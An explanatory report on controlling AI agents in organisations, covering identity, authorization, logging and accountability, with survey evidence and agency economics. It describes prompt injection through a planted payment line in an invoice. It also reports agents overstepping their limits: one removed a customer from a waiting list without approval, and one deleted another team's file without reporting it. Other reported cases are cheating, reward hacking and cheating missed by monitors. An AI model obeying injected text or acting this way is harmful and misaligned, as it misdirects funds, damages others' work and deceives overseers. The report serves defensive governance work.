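# Governing AI agents inside organisations: identity, authorization, observability, explainability and accountability

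## AI agents and the controls organisations place on people

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, pursues a task by acting on other computer systems. It plans a step, takes it, observes the result and repeats until the task is done. Organisations already use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, which requires access to company data and sometimes company money. Employers have long limited the harm from staff mistakes and theft by restricting what each person can access, keeping records, requiring second signatures and holding someone responsible. Security agencies, standards bodies, researchers and software companies are now trying to determine which of these controls suit agents and what should replace those that do not.

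### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model and the software around it. The model plans, and a "harness" turns its output into actions and returns the results to it as input. Further software, the "scaffold", supplies particular tools, memory and access to services. The harness runs a loop of planning, acting and observing, and Reid and colleagues do not count a system without that loop as an agent. They caution that by "plan" they mean only output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it.

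A chatbot only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. If a chatbot drafts a letter refusing an insurance claim, somebody still has to send it, whereas an agent with access to the mail system can send the letter itself. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on company computers, gives a definition an IT department could apply. An agent is software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that affect its surroundings, such as a browser, the file system or a command line. A commercial coding assistant meets those conditions, and so does a script of a few dozen lines that an employee wrote without telling anyone.

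Ordinary software also acts on other systems, but a programmer fixes its steps in advance, as in a payroll program that pays thousands of people every month. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, distinguishes agents from fixed scripts by whether they change their behaviour when their observations change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, makes the same contrast in terms of security. A conventional service account (a login that belongs to a program) runs a stable program against resources that somebody chose beforehand. An agent picks its tools while it runs, and whatever a tool returns can influence the next choice. Whoever sets up the agent therefore cannot specify its exact steps in advance.

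The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) applies it to any component that takes a prompt and gives a response, with or without tools, and notes that other writers require tool use, planning or some control over the order of execution. The stricter usage is more helpful for governance, since a component that only returns text cannot take actions such as moving money. Government guidance also leans towards the stricter usage. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate issued with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, describes systems that rely on a model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions.

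ASD (2026) relays a small example of an AI agent acting in practice, from an ABC News report of 10 August. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

### A claims agent

In this invented example, an insurer runs a claims agent that works for a clerk in the claims department. The agent reads claim files and may pay up to €500 without approval; a person must approve anything above that. The set-up is plausible, since Reid and colleagues mention an internal claims-processing pipeline as a system that one organisation can govern on its own, and the firms they consulted included insurers.

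A clerk asks the agent to settle a claim of €380 for a stolen bicycle. The harness gives the model the clerk's request and a list of available tools. The model first outputs a request for the claim file, which the harness sends to the claims database. The database returns the file, which becomes part of the model's input. The model next outputs a request for the terms of the customer's policy, and then a request to pay €380 into the customer's account. The payment system makes the payment, the model produces a short report for the clerk, and the loop ends.

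Each of those requests is a tool call, which is an agent's request that makes a system outside the model read, write, send or pay something. Surapani and colleagues include low-risk reads in their definition as well as high-consequence writes, because permission matters for both. The insurer can also run many copies of the agent at once. Each running copy, with its own claim and context, is an instance.

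A tool call succeeds only if the receiving system accepts the credential sent with it, which is a key, token or certificate that serves as proof of identity or permission. The payment system checks the credential and any limits attached to it, but not what the payment is for. Many agents carry an API key, a secret string that gives access to a service. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) point out in *Back to the Future* (2026) that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or program holding it can make the call. It also tends to give access to far more than one task requires. If the insurer's key can pay any amount and the €500 limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, a payment of €5,000 will go through whenever the model produces the request.

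### Authority, permission and checks

The vocabulary for controlling such a system comes mostly from offices and from computer security, and most of it is older than language models.

A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The claims agent's two principals are the clerk who asked for the settlement and the insurer that set the payment limit. Surapani and colleagues also count agents and tools as principals, but they still treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority. *Delegation* means passing authority to someone else, as when a department head going on leave lets a deputy sign invoices. The *delegation chain* records who passed authority to whom. In this case, authority passed from the insurer to the head of claims, then to the clerk, then to the agent. If the claims agent hands a fraud check to a second agent, the chain grows by one link.

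*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorization* determines whether that party may do what it requests. A guard who compares a face with the photograph on a badge is authenticating the person, while whether the badge opens the server room is a matter of authorization. NIST's glossary entry for *authenticate* refers to verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", and one of the many definitions in its entry for *authorization* is the process of verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. People easily confuse the two, and with agents this confusion causes problems. The payment system may correctly establish that a request comes from the claims agent without establishing whether the clerk wanted that customer paid.

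*Least privilege* is the rule that an actor holds only the permissions its current task needs. For example, a temporary mailroom worker gets a key only to the mailroom. NIST's definition of *least privilege*, which dates back to at least 2015, already covers "processes acting on behalf of users", so the principle applies to agents as it stands. It is hard to apply to them in practice because nobody knows beforehand what steps they will take.

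*Separation of duties* is the rule that no single actor may both propose and approve a sensitive action. NIST's entry *SoD* gives the example of a payroll office, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce the rule by defining roles that no user may hold together. It can also enforce the rule at the moment of access, by letting any authorised user take the first step and requiring a different one to take the second. The rule applies to the claims agent for payments above €500, so the agent can propose a payment of €2,000 but a person has to approve it. Enforcement at the moment of access works only where the system can tell two users apart, which is easy with employees but much harder with copies of one program.

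*Prompt injection* is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. The closest office equivalent is a stranger slipping an employee a note that says to ignore the boss and do something else, and the employee obeying. In the claims department, the planted text could be a line in a repair invoice that a customer uploads, telling the reader to pay €480 into a different account. Surapani and colleagues class this as a way around authorization as well as a flaw in the model. The agent is the real claims agent, its credential is valid and the amount is under the limit, so every check passes and the invoice's author gets to use the clerk's authority.

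### The four pillars

The comparison between that stranger's note and prompt injection comes from Tyler Akidau's essay *Posthuman: We All Built Agents. Nobody Built HR.*, which the technology publisher O'Reilly published on April 8, 2026. Akidau argues that companies survive with imperfect people because they have institutions for managing them, and that agents have had little impact inside large companies because nobody has built equivalent institutions for agents. He says these institutions must allow for agents being less predictable, more capable with software and more obedient than employees. He groups what is missing into four "pillars".

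First, every instance of an agent should have its own cryptographic *identity*, tied to its task and to the person or chain of delegation behind it. Akidau compares the common alternative, a shared key, to a whole department using one badge to enter the building.

An agent's *authorization* should cover one task and expire when the task ends. Absolute prohibitions, such as a rule that an agent may never write to the financial ledger, should override any permission. An agent acting for a person should have only the permissions that both it and the person hold. Akidau compares this to a visitor's badge, which lets the visitor go only where both visitors and their escort are allowed.

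The third pillar combines observability and explainability. Observability means being able to establish what an agent did, and explainability means being able to reconstruct why and justify it to a third party such as a regulator or customer. Akidau wants a complete record of inputs, outputs and tool calls, along with the versions of the model, prompt and tools used.

The last pillar is *accountability and control*. Accountability means that an identified party must answer for an agent's conduct and can face consequences. Control covers ways to stop an agent, limits on its spending, and graded autonomy, under which the agent does some things alone and needs approval for others. The claims agent's €500 threshold is a simple example of graded autonomy. All four pillars require the rules and records to be kept in systems the agent cannot reach or alter.

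Akidau has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, as the essay discloses. Redpanda's *Resources from Tyler Akidau* lists him as the company's chief technology officer. It also shows that Redpanda announced limited availability of its Agentic Data Plane in February 2026, two months before the essay, and published a company post on the "four pillars" in June. The essay attributes the problem to "missing infrastructure between agents and your data", a gap that Redpanda sells this product to fill. Redpanda's *ADP overview* presents the product as part of the answer to a need for one central layer through which all agent interactions flow. The essay offers principles but no measurements, so its argument needs evidence from elsewhere.

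Some support for Akidau's framework comes from NIST, which has no product to sell. In February 2026 its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), invited comments on a very similar list: identification, authentication, authorization, auditing, and the prevention of prompt injection. Auditing included non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that nobody can later deny an action. Much of the framework was therefore already under discussion when Akidau wrote. The overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both lists grew out of the same tradition of managing logins and permissions. Akidau's own contribution is mostly managerial, as the NIST draft has no heading for explaining a decision to a customer, stopping an agent, or trusting it with more as it proves itself. Reid and colleagues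 also include evaluation, which means establishing whether a system is fit for its purpose before and during use. An employer with perfect badges and records would still be in trouble if it never checked whether new staff could do the job. Akidau doesn't make evaluation a separate pillar, but he touches on it when he asks who reviews an agent's performance.

### How each notion rests on the one before

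The order of the pillars matters. Suppose the planted line in the repair invoice worked and €480 went to the wrong account.

If forty instances of the claims agent share one key, no system can tell them apart, so the insurer cannot give a particular instance permission to pay a particular claim. It also cannot combine the agent's permissions with the clerk's. If the clerk had been a trainee with a personal limit of €200, Akidau's visitor-badge rule would have stopped the payment, but only if the request carried both identities. Authorization therefore needs identity. Identity alone would let the insurer find out which instance paid the thief, but it would not have stopped the payment.

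Observability depends on identity and, more loosely, on authorization. If an insurer recorded every action of an agent with unlimited permissions, the log would show the payment, but not whether it broke a rule, unless the log also recorded what the instance was allowed to do at that moment. If the log records only the shared key, the investigator cannot sort the actions by instance or by clerk.

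To explain the payment, the insurer needs a record of the invoice as the model received it, the steps that followed, and the versions of the model and instructions in use at the time. Anything missing from that record is hard to recover afterwards.

Accountability draws on all of this. The insurer traces the payment to the instance that made it, then to the clerk's request, and then to whoever decided that uploaded invoices could reach an agent with power to pay. It can shut down only the affected instance, provided that instance does not share a key with the others. The record then shows which other payments to check.

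Identity and authorization also depend on accountability in one respect. Surapani and colleagues want an organisation to establish an agent's owner, business purpose and permitted tools before issuing any credential. Somebody has to choose the €500 figure and answer for that choice, and if nobody was given that responsibility, an identity system or log cannot assign it afterwards.

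## The claim that missing institutions hold agents back

In the O'Reilly essay, Akidau blames missing institutions, not weak models, for the many company agents that never get beyond demonstrations in a test environment. Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Agents can already do useful work that organisations do not give them.
2. Organisations withhold that work because they cannot limit what agents do, see what they did, or trace it to a responsible person.
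3. Companies succeed with imperfect employees because they have structures that do these things for people.
4. Somebody can build equivalent structures for agents.
5. Once the structures exist, organisations will hand over the work.

"Holding agents back" could mean three things. Missing controls might stop the insurer from running its claims agent at all. They might lead it to run the agent with a €500 limit when it would otherwise have chosen €5,000. Or the insurer might set a generous limit anyway and lose money that better controls would have saved. The evidence is weak for the first effect (on use), mixed for the second (on autonomy) and strongest for the third (on safety).

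### Unused ability

The main evidence that agents can do more than they are used for comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models. In one part, Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

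The growth was smooth. If better models were the only cause, it should have jumped at each release. Anthropic infers that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

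Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measurements are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and no insurer would leave an agent to handle claims unattended at that rate. Companies that sell AI also stand to gain if people believe there is an overhang. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar case.

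A model that can do a task may still not do it every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and gave them to 18 models. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers, and the same five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew on this measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points on complete sets.

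Errors compound in a similar way when an agent works through a task. If a claim takes ten steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the agent settles the claim correctly about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation may be too pessimistic. Kelly and colleagues tested single questions without tools, and they picked questions that at least one model had got wrong. Misread images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Their scores are therefore not failure rates for office work, though they do show that consistency still lags behind ability in the newest models.

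One result from the same study supports Akidau's argument. Four people attempted the first question in each set, using only pen and paper. After the researchers discarded every question that fewer than three of the four could solve, 90.8% of the remaining answers were correct. The human and model scores are not strictly comparable, since people saw only one question per set. Still, employers evidently manage with staff who make mistakes on easy tasks, so unreliability alone does not explain why they could not do the same with agents.

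### Why organisations hold back

Akidau bases his claim that missing controls hold agents back on conversations with chief information officers and chief technology officers. He reports that they rarely complain about agents lacking intelligence and instead tell him, "I can't trust them with my data." As an executive at a data infrastructure company, he probably hears this more often than most people do. The remark is also ambiguous, because the officers may be worried about the lack of controls or about the agents' mistakes.

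Reid and colleagues provide a more independent view. They consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and thank ten of them in the acknowledgements. They found two dominant patterns of deployment as of mid-2026. In one, employees use agents internally for work such as coding, research and scheduling, where a person can review the result or a program can test it. In the other, companies put agents in front of customers but restrict them tightly. For example, an agent might extract information from submitted documents, or answer queries by following a handbook and refuse when it finds no relevant source.

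Reid and colleagues link the tight restrictions on customer-facing agents to reputational risk and, in sectors such as finance, to regulation. This fits Akidau's account fairly well, since companies are most cautious where they would be held most accountable. But Reid and colleagues could not tell what viable uses exist for flexible, highly autonomous customer-facing agents. Start-ups tolerate more risk and can design their governance from scratch, yet most of the agent start-ups known to Reid and colleagues supply tightly scoped agents. That could mean that controls are not the main obstacle, or only that start-ups sell to cautious customers.

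People who build agents mostly attribute their caution to concerns about reliability rather than to missing institutions. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom worked on systems in production or pilot use. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Of the agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. The teams said they restricted their agents deliberately, to keep them reliable. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which evaluates models in simulated workplaces, cites these findings and argues that gaps in model capabilities help explain such caution.

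This is the best evidence against Akidau's diagnosis, but the sample favours the reliability explanation. It includes only agents that reached users, so it omits any project that a compliance department refused. The respondents were builders, who may worry about different things from the officers who control access to company data. Pan and colleagues also recruited largely through agent events and their own professional networks. They finished collecting data in November 2025, several generations of models ago. Even in this sample, five of the 20 interviewed teams had trouble fitting their agents into older systems with security and compliance requirements, which limited what the agents could do or where the teams could deploy them.

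In practice the two explanations overlap, because the teams dealt with unreliable agents by building controls around them. One team's agent can read live systems and write bug reports but cannot change them. Other teams run automatic checks on an agent's changes before they reach production, and one gives its agent only the permissions of the person using it. The less reliable an agent is, the more controls a company needs to use it. Akidau and his critics disagree about what would happen if the controls improved but the models stayed the same.

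### Value, cost and the pace of change

A company may also hold back because it doubts that more agents would be profitable. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year before. One in five said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. These figures cover all AI, including chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

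One explanation for the gap is that companies have added AI to procedures they designed for people. An AI agent that settles a claim in two minutes saves the customer little time if the file has already waited a week in another department's queue. Tinkoff and colleagues define "high performers" as the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of profit and significant value. Nearly three quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with only a quarter of the other respondents. Tara Balakrishnan, a McKinsey associate partner, says in the report that an organisation's ability to absorb change is increasingly the limiting factor.

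Boileau, De Pommerol and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* The article presents two 2026 surveys by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, one of 130 chief information and technology officers and one of 70 chief executives and board-level executives at large companies. Among the technology officers, 68% named finding and retraining staff as their binding constraint. Almost half said their funding would support a productivity gain of only 1% to 10%, whereas 64% of the chief executives expected 11% to 20%. Oliver Wyman and McKinsey both advise on reorganisation, so they have an interest in finding that companies need to reorganise. Akidau has an interest in a different explanation. These interests are a reason to discount all of the diagnoses somewhat.

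Forrester, a technology analyst firm, questions whether anybody should want agents to have the autonomy they now lack. It points out that companies do not maximise their employees' autonomy, and asks why software should be different. It concludes that "autonomy is a design choice". On this view, the claims agent's €500 limit may be what the insurer wants. In that case, companies would not be holding back deployments that better infrastructure would allow.

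Forrester nonetheless recommends much of what Akidau does. It wants companies to keep an inventory of their agents, give each one a distinct identity and a known sponsor, limit its permissions, and be able to intervene when it misbehaves. It calls these "no regrets" investments, meaning they would be worthwhile whether or not agents become highly autonomous. If that is right, the case for the pillars doesn't depend on Akidau's explanation of slow deployment. Forrester has a commercial interest here too, since it sells advice on these matters and uses the commentary to promote its events.

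### Borrowing structures from the workplace

Akidau's workplace comparison is better supported. Reid and colleagues agree that organisations can extend some of their existing controls on people, such as limited permissions and audit trails, to agents.

But those practices never work alone. Akidau himself notes that employers screen applicants for trustworthiness, that employees object to instructions they disagree with, and that the threat of dismissal or prosecution pushes people to tell the truth. The success of ordinary companies shows that all of these work on people in combination, but not how well permissions and records would work without the vetting, the objections and the fear of punishment.

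Companies can build some equivalents for agents, since the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had already done so. In April 2026 Akidau wrote that useful pieces existed, such as short-lived access tokens and tools for recording agent activity, but that no enterprise had assembled the full set. His prediction is therefore untested, because no company has been able to see whether it gives agents more work once the full set is in place. The nearest thing to a case study in these sources is Lendi, a mortgage company whose agents succeed, according to Forrester, because of years of investment in shared data, platform services and reusable business functions. Lendi's experience supports the general idea that groundwork comes first, although much of that groundwork served to make the agents useful rather than to restrain them.

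### Agents arrive before the controls

Surveys suggest that most companies start using agents before they build controls for them, so missing controls don't seem to stop adoption. For *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. All were directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes, and half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents, which Deloitte describes as having capabilities such as clear boundaries on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails that capture the full chain of an agent's actions.

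Yet 74% of the same respondents expected their companies to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027. Even if that group included everyone with mature governance, more than half of all respondents expected such use at a company that did not yet have mature governance. They may have hoped to catch up, but the gap had not stopped them from planning to use agents. Deloitte sought out organisations at the leading edge of AI, so companies in general may have been further behind. Deloitte also sells help with agents, so its advice to build governance early would bring it business.

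The Oliver Wyman surveys, a year later, found that many companies had deployed agents before setting up governance. Boileau and colleagues report that 27% of technology officers had bought or built a governance platform before they had any agents, while 60% were adding governance to an already sizeable collection of agents. When asked, only 10% could describe core governance information for every agent in production. That is about 13 of the 130 respondents, so the exact percentage matters less than how low it is.

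Agents are still spreading, at least in large companies. Tinkoff and colleagues asked organisations about systems that can autonomously plan and execute several steps of a workflow. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling such agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. Large companies can more easily afford controls, so this gap is compatible with Akidau's view, but the growth is hard to reconcile with his description of a field with almost no agents in use. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential information, so companies have not kept agents away from sensitive data either.

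Coding agents have spread fastest. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from outside customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. In a later analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic wrote that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Reid and colleagues attribute the success of coding agents to the ease of checking their work, since a program can test code and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified person has to judge the result.

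Software teams also had suitable controls before agents arrived. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, only one let its agent explore without a fixed workflow. That agent was also among the most closely contained. It ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no lasting harm, and the team put its changes through rigorous automated testing. Coding therefore fits both Akidau's account and the reliability explanation.

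Consumers have adopted agents faster still. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half. Muse can browse the web, send emails and buy things. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of these people use it every day, most commonly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200. In the first week, Meta had to work with Stripe, its payment processor, to raise credit limits. All these figures come from Zuckerberg, speaking to investment analysts.

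Akidau could reply that his argument doesn't cover such products, because it concerns software that acts autonomously in a company's production systems, and he grants that AI assistants have succeeded. This reply works for Muse, but less well for a coding agent that plans its own steps, uses tools and runs for 45 minutes without approval. Such an agent differs from the software he describes mainly in where it acts. If every widely adopted agent counts as an assistant, no evidence could count against the claim.

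The speed of consumer adoption supports a narrower version of the claim. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers can approve an agent for themselves, while an employee has to satisfy risk and compliance departments, which slows institutions down. An insurer also has reasons for caution that a shopper lacks, because it answers to a regulator and handles other people's money. Better controls could plausibly get some agents through risk and compliance review. The claim that missing institutions limit the use of agents is therefore more credible for regulated and customer-facing work than as an explanation of agent adoption in general.

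### How much freedom agents get

Individual users often grant agents more autonomy without any new infrastructure. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching for trouble. Some users may have been changing a default setting they disliked, and people who keep using the tool for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Even so, the pattern suggests that familiarity can serve some of the functions Akidau assigns to institutions, at least when a programmer is watching a single agent.

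The clearest sign that changing controls can give agents more autonomy also comes from Anthropic. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which suggests that many were approving out of habit. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, an automated alternative to manual review, would become standard on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure Anthropic tested, and it lets the agent work for longer without stopping. Among business customers who adopted it, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes). This is what Akidau would predict, but the evidence comes from the vendor, and the customers who chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

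Tinkoff and colleagues found a similar association across companies. High performers were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions, and also much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. There were only 92 high performers, and causation could run in either direction, because a company with more agents has more to guard against.

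The Oliver Wyman results show that weak controls and tight restrictions can coexist. Boileau and colleagues report that 70% of technology officers require human approval at each step, and 90% could not describe the core governance information for all their agents, so at least 60% must be in both groups. Akidau would say that these companies rely on this inefficient way of working because they have no better way to stay in control. Pan and colleagues would say that they require approval because the agents make mistakes. Both are probably right to some extent, and none of these surveys can separate the two effects.

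### How safely organisations use them

Missing controls do not always lead to tighter restrictions. In the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from outside customers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as steps increase, and that experienced users, who grant more freedom, may take on more of the complex work. If the first explanation is right, some agents get more freedom because supervising each step is less practical, whether or not another control has replaced that supervision.

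So far the stakes have mostly been low. Anthropic estimated that 80% of the sampled calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications from limited context, so it could have missed safeguards elsewhere in a customer's system. Anthropic expects riskier uses to become more common as agents spread from software into fields such as finance. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed prioritised output quality over security and relied on restrictions such as read-only access, which would have to be lifted before an agent could pay a claim.

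Reid and colleagues describe governance readiness as increasingly the barrier to operating *safely*, and write that anyone can deploy an agent but that readiness determines whether an organisation *should*. This version of the claim is consistent with rapid adoption, and is even strengthened by it. It also depends less on survey answers, because the benefit follows from what the controls do, as when the payment system enforces the claims agent's limit. The surveys counted missing controls but did not compare losses at companies with and without them, so it is unknown how much money the controls would save or how much harm they would prevent.

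## How agents differ from employees

In the O'Reilly essay, Akidau gives three reasons why companies cannot manage agents exactly like staff. Agents fail in unfamiliar ways, such as stating something false without the inconsistencies that might expose a person doing the same. They work faster than people and can operate more systems, so a misunderstanding spreads further before anyone notices. They also tend to carry out bad plans that a human colleague would question. Reid and colleagues add that copies of one agent share its flaws, that an agent's identity may be short-lived, and that neither dismissal nor legal liability deters it.

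The differences between AI agents and employees matter more for some controls than for others. Employers choose whom to hire (selection), reward good work (incentives), watch what people do (monitoring) and punish misconduct (sanction). Economists have a theory of why these four controls are necessary, and it helps show which of them depend on something AI agents lack.

### Why employers need controls

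Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service and delegates some decisions to that person. Economists call this person the agent, but this section uses "worker" to avoid confusion with AI agents. If both parties pursue their own interests, the worker will not always act in the principal's. The principal can offer incentives and pay for monitoring, which in the paper includes budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. The worker can also pay for guarantees of good conduct, known as bonding. The harm that remains is called the residual loss. The total cost of delegating is the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss, so a sensible employer tolerates some misconduct when preventing it would cost more than the harm it causes.

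Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) analyses contracts in which the principal cannot see the worker's effort. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. A fixed wage gives him no reason to try hard. Paying him by running time does, but it also makes his income depend on luck, which he dislikes. With the values Holmström chose, the best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)² for a running time of x, and the repairman supplies an effort of 1/2. If the owner could observe effort, the repairman would earn a fixed wage and supply an effort of 1, and the machine would run twice as long on average.

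Holmström also proved that any further information about the worker's effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), uses burglary insurance as an example. A burglary is evidence that the customer took too few precautions, so the customer should pay a fixed amount of the loss. If precautions do not affect how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss is no further evidence of the customer's care, and the insurer should cover the rest.

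The conflict in this model arises because the worker finds effort unpleasant. Holmström notes that the conflict can disappear if the worker does not mind effort up to the level the principal wants. An AI agent is close to this case, because it does not tire or prefer leisure to work, and the company pays for its computing. Ordinary shirking is therefore a much smaller problem with agents.

A conflict of goals can still arise in another way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that designers choose an AI system's goal, so it should in principle match their own. But they have to express that goal as a reward, a score that training teaches the system to increase, and the score never captures everything they care about. Where the score differs from what they care about, the system can score well while serving its owner badly.

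### Selection

Job applicants know more about their own ability and honesty than employers do, so employers use interviews, references and qualifications to assess them. Akidau argues that companies can give a database administrator broad access because they vetted that person first, whereas agents "haven't been through any of that filtering".

Training and the choice of model are both forms of selection. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security start-up launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in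 a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of model can change the rate more than seventyfold, and the supplier's name alone does not reliably predict it.

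Organisations can test agents more thoroughly than they can test job applicants, so in this respect selection works better for agents. People remember previous attempts and behave well when they know someone is assessing them. Testing one applicant also reveals little about the next, whereas testing one copy of an agent is informative about all the others.

Vetting goes out of date sooner for an agent than for an employee. Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, warn that an agent that passes its tests today may behave differently tomorrow if the model, the instructions or the data change. An insurer that vetted its claims agent in March may in effect be running an unvetted one in April. Even the model with the best score, GPT-6.2 Astra, sometimes cheated in testing. If its rate carried over to claims work, which the tests do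 not establish, an agent handling 10,000 claims would cheat on about 80 of them.

### Incentives

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) treat the reward used to train a model as the counterpart of whatever motivates an employee. The main difference is that an employer can offer a bonus at any time, whereas a model's developer sets the reward during training, which is finished before most companies buy the model. Xian and colleagues cite research suggesting that the promise of a tip can influence a model's behaviour. Such a promise is only another instruction, because the model never receives any money.

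Rewards for employees and AI agents go wrong in similar ways. In his lecture, Holmström describes the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonus incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an OpenAI system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

They also draw on a result by Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs with several parts. If an employer can measure only one part, rewarding it strongly pulls effort away from the rest, as when a school pays teachers by test scores and they neglect creative problem-solving. It can be better to reward the measurable part less, or not at all. Similarly, if the insurer kept rewriting its claims agent's instructions to reduce settlement times, it would probably get fast settlements and careless fraud checks.

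Losing performance pay as a tool is less serious than it sounds. After studying the subject for 25 years, Holmström concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms often do damage and that companies should typically avoid them. Many employers already rely mainly on the other functions.

### Monitoring

Companies can monitor agents far more closely than people. An insurer can record everything that enters and leaves the model, which would be intolerable for a clerk. It can also give the same claim to ten fresh copies of the agent to see whether a mistake recurs. Holmström recommends comparing workers who faced the same conditions, because this helps to separate effort from luck. A company can repeat those conditions almost exactly with agents.

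Even a complete record of an agent's activity has to be reviewed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used a language model to search other models' full reasoning and actions for cheating. The institute checked this monitor against examples that people had identified, and it treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

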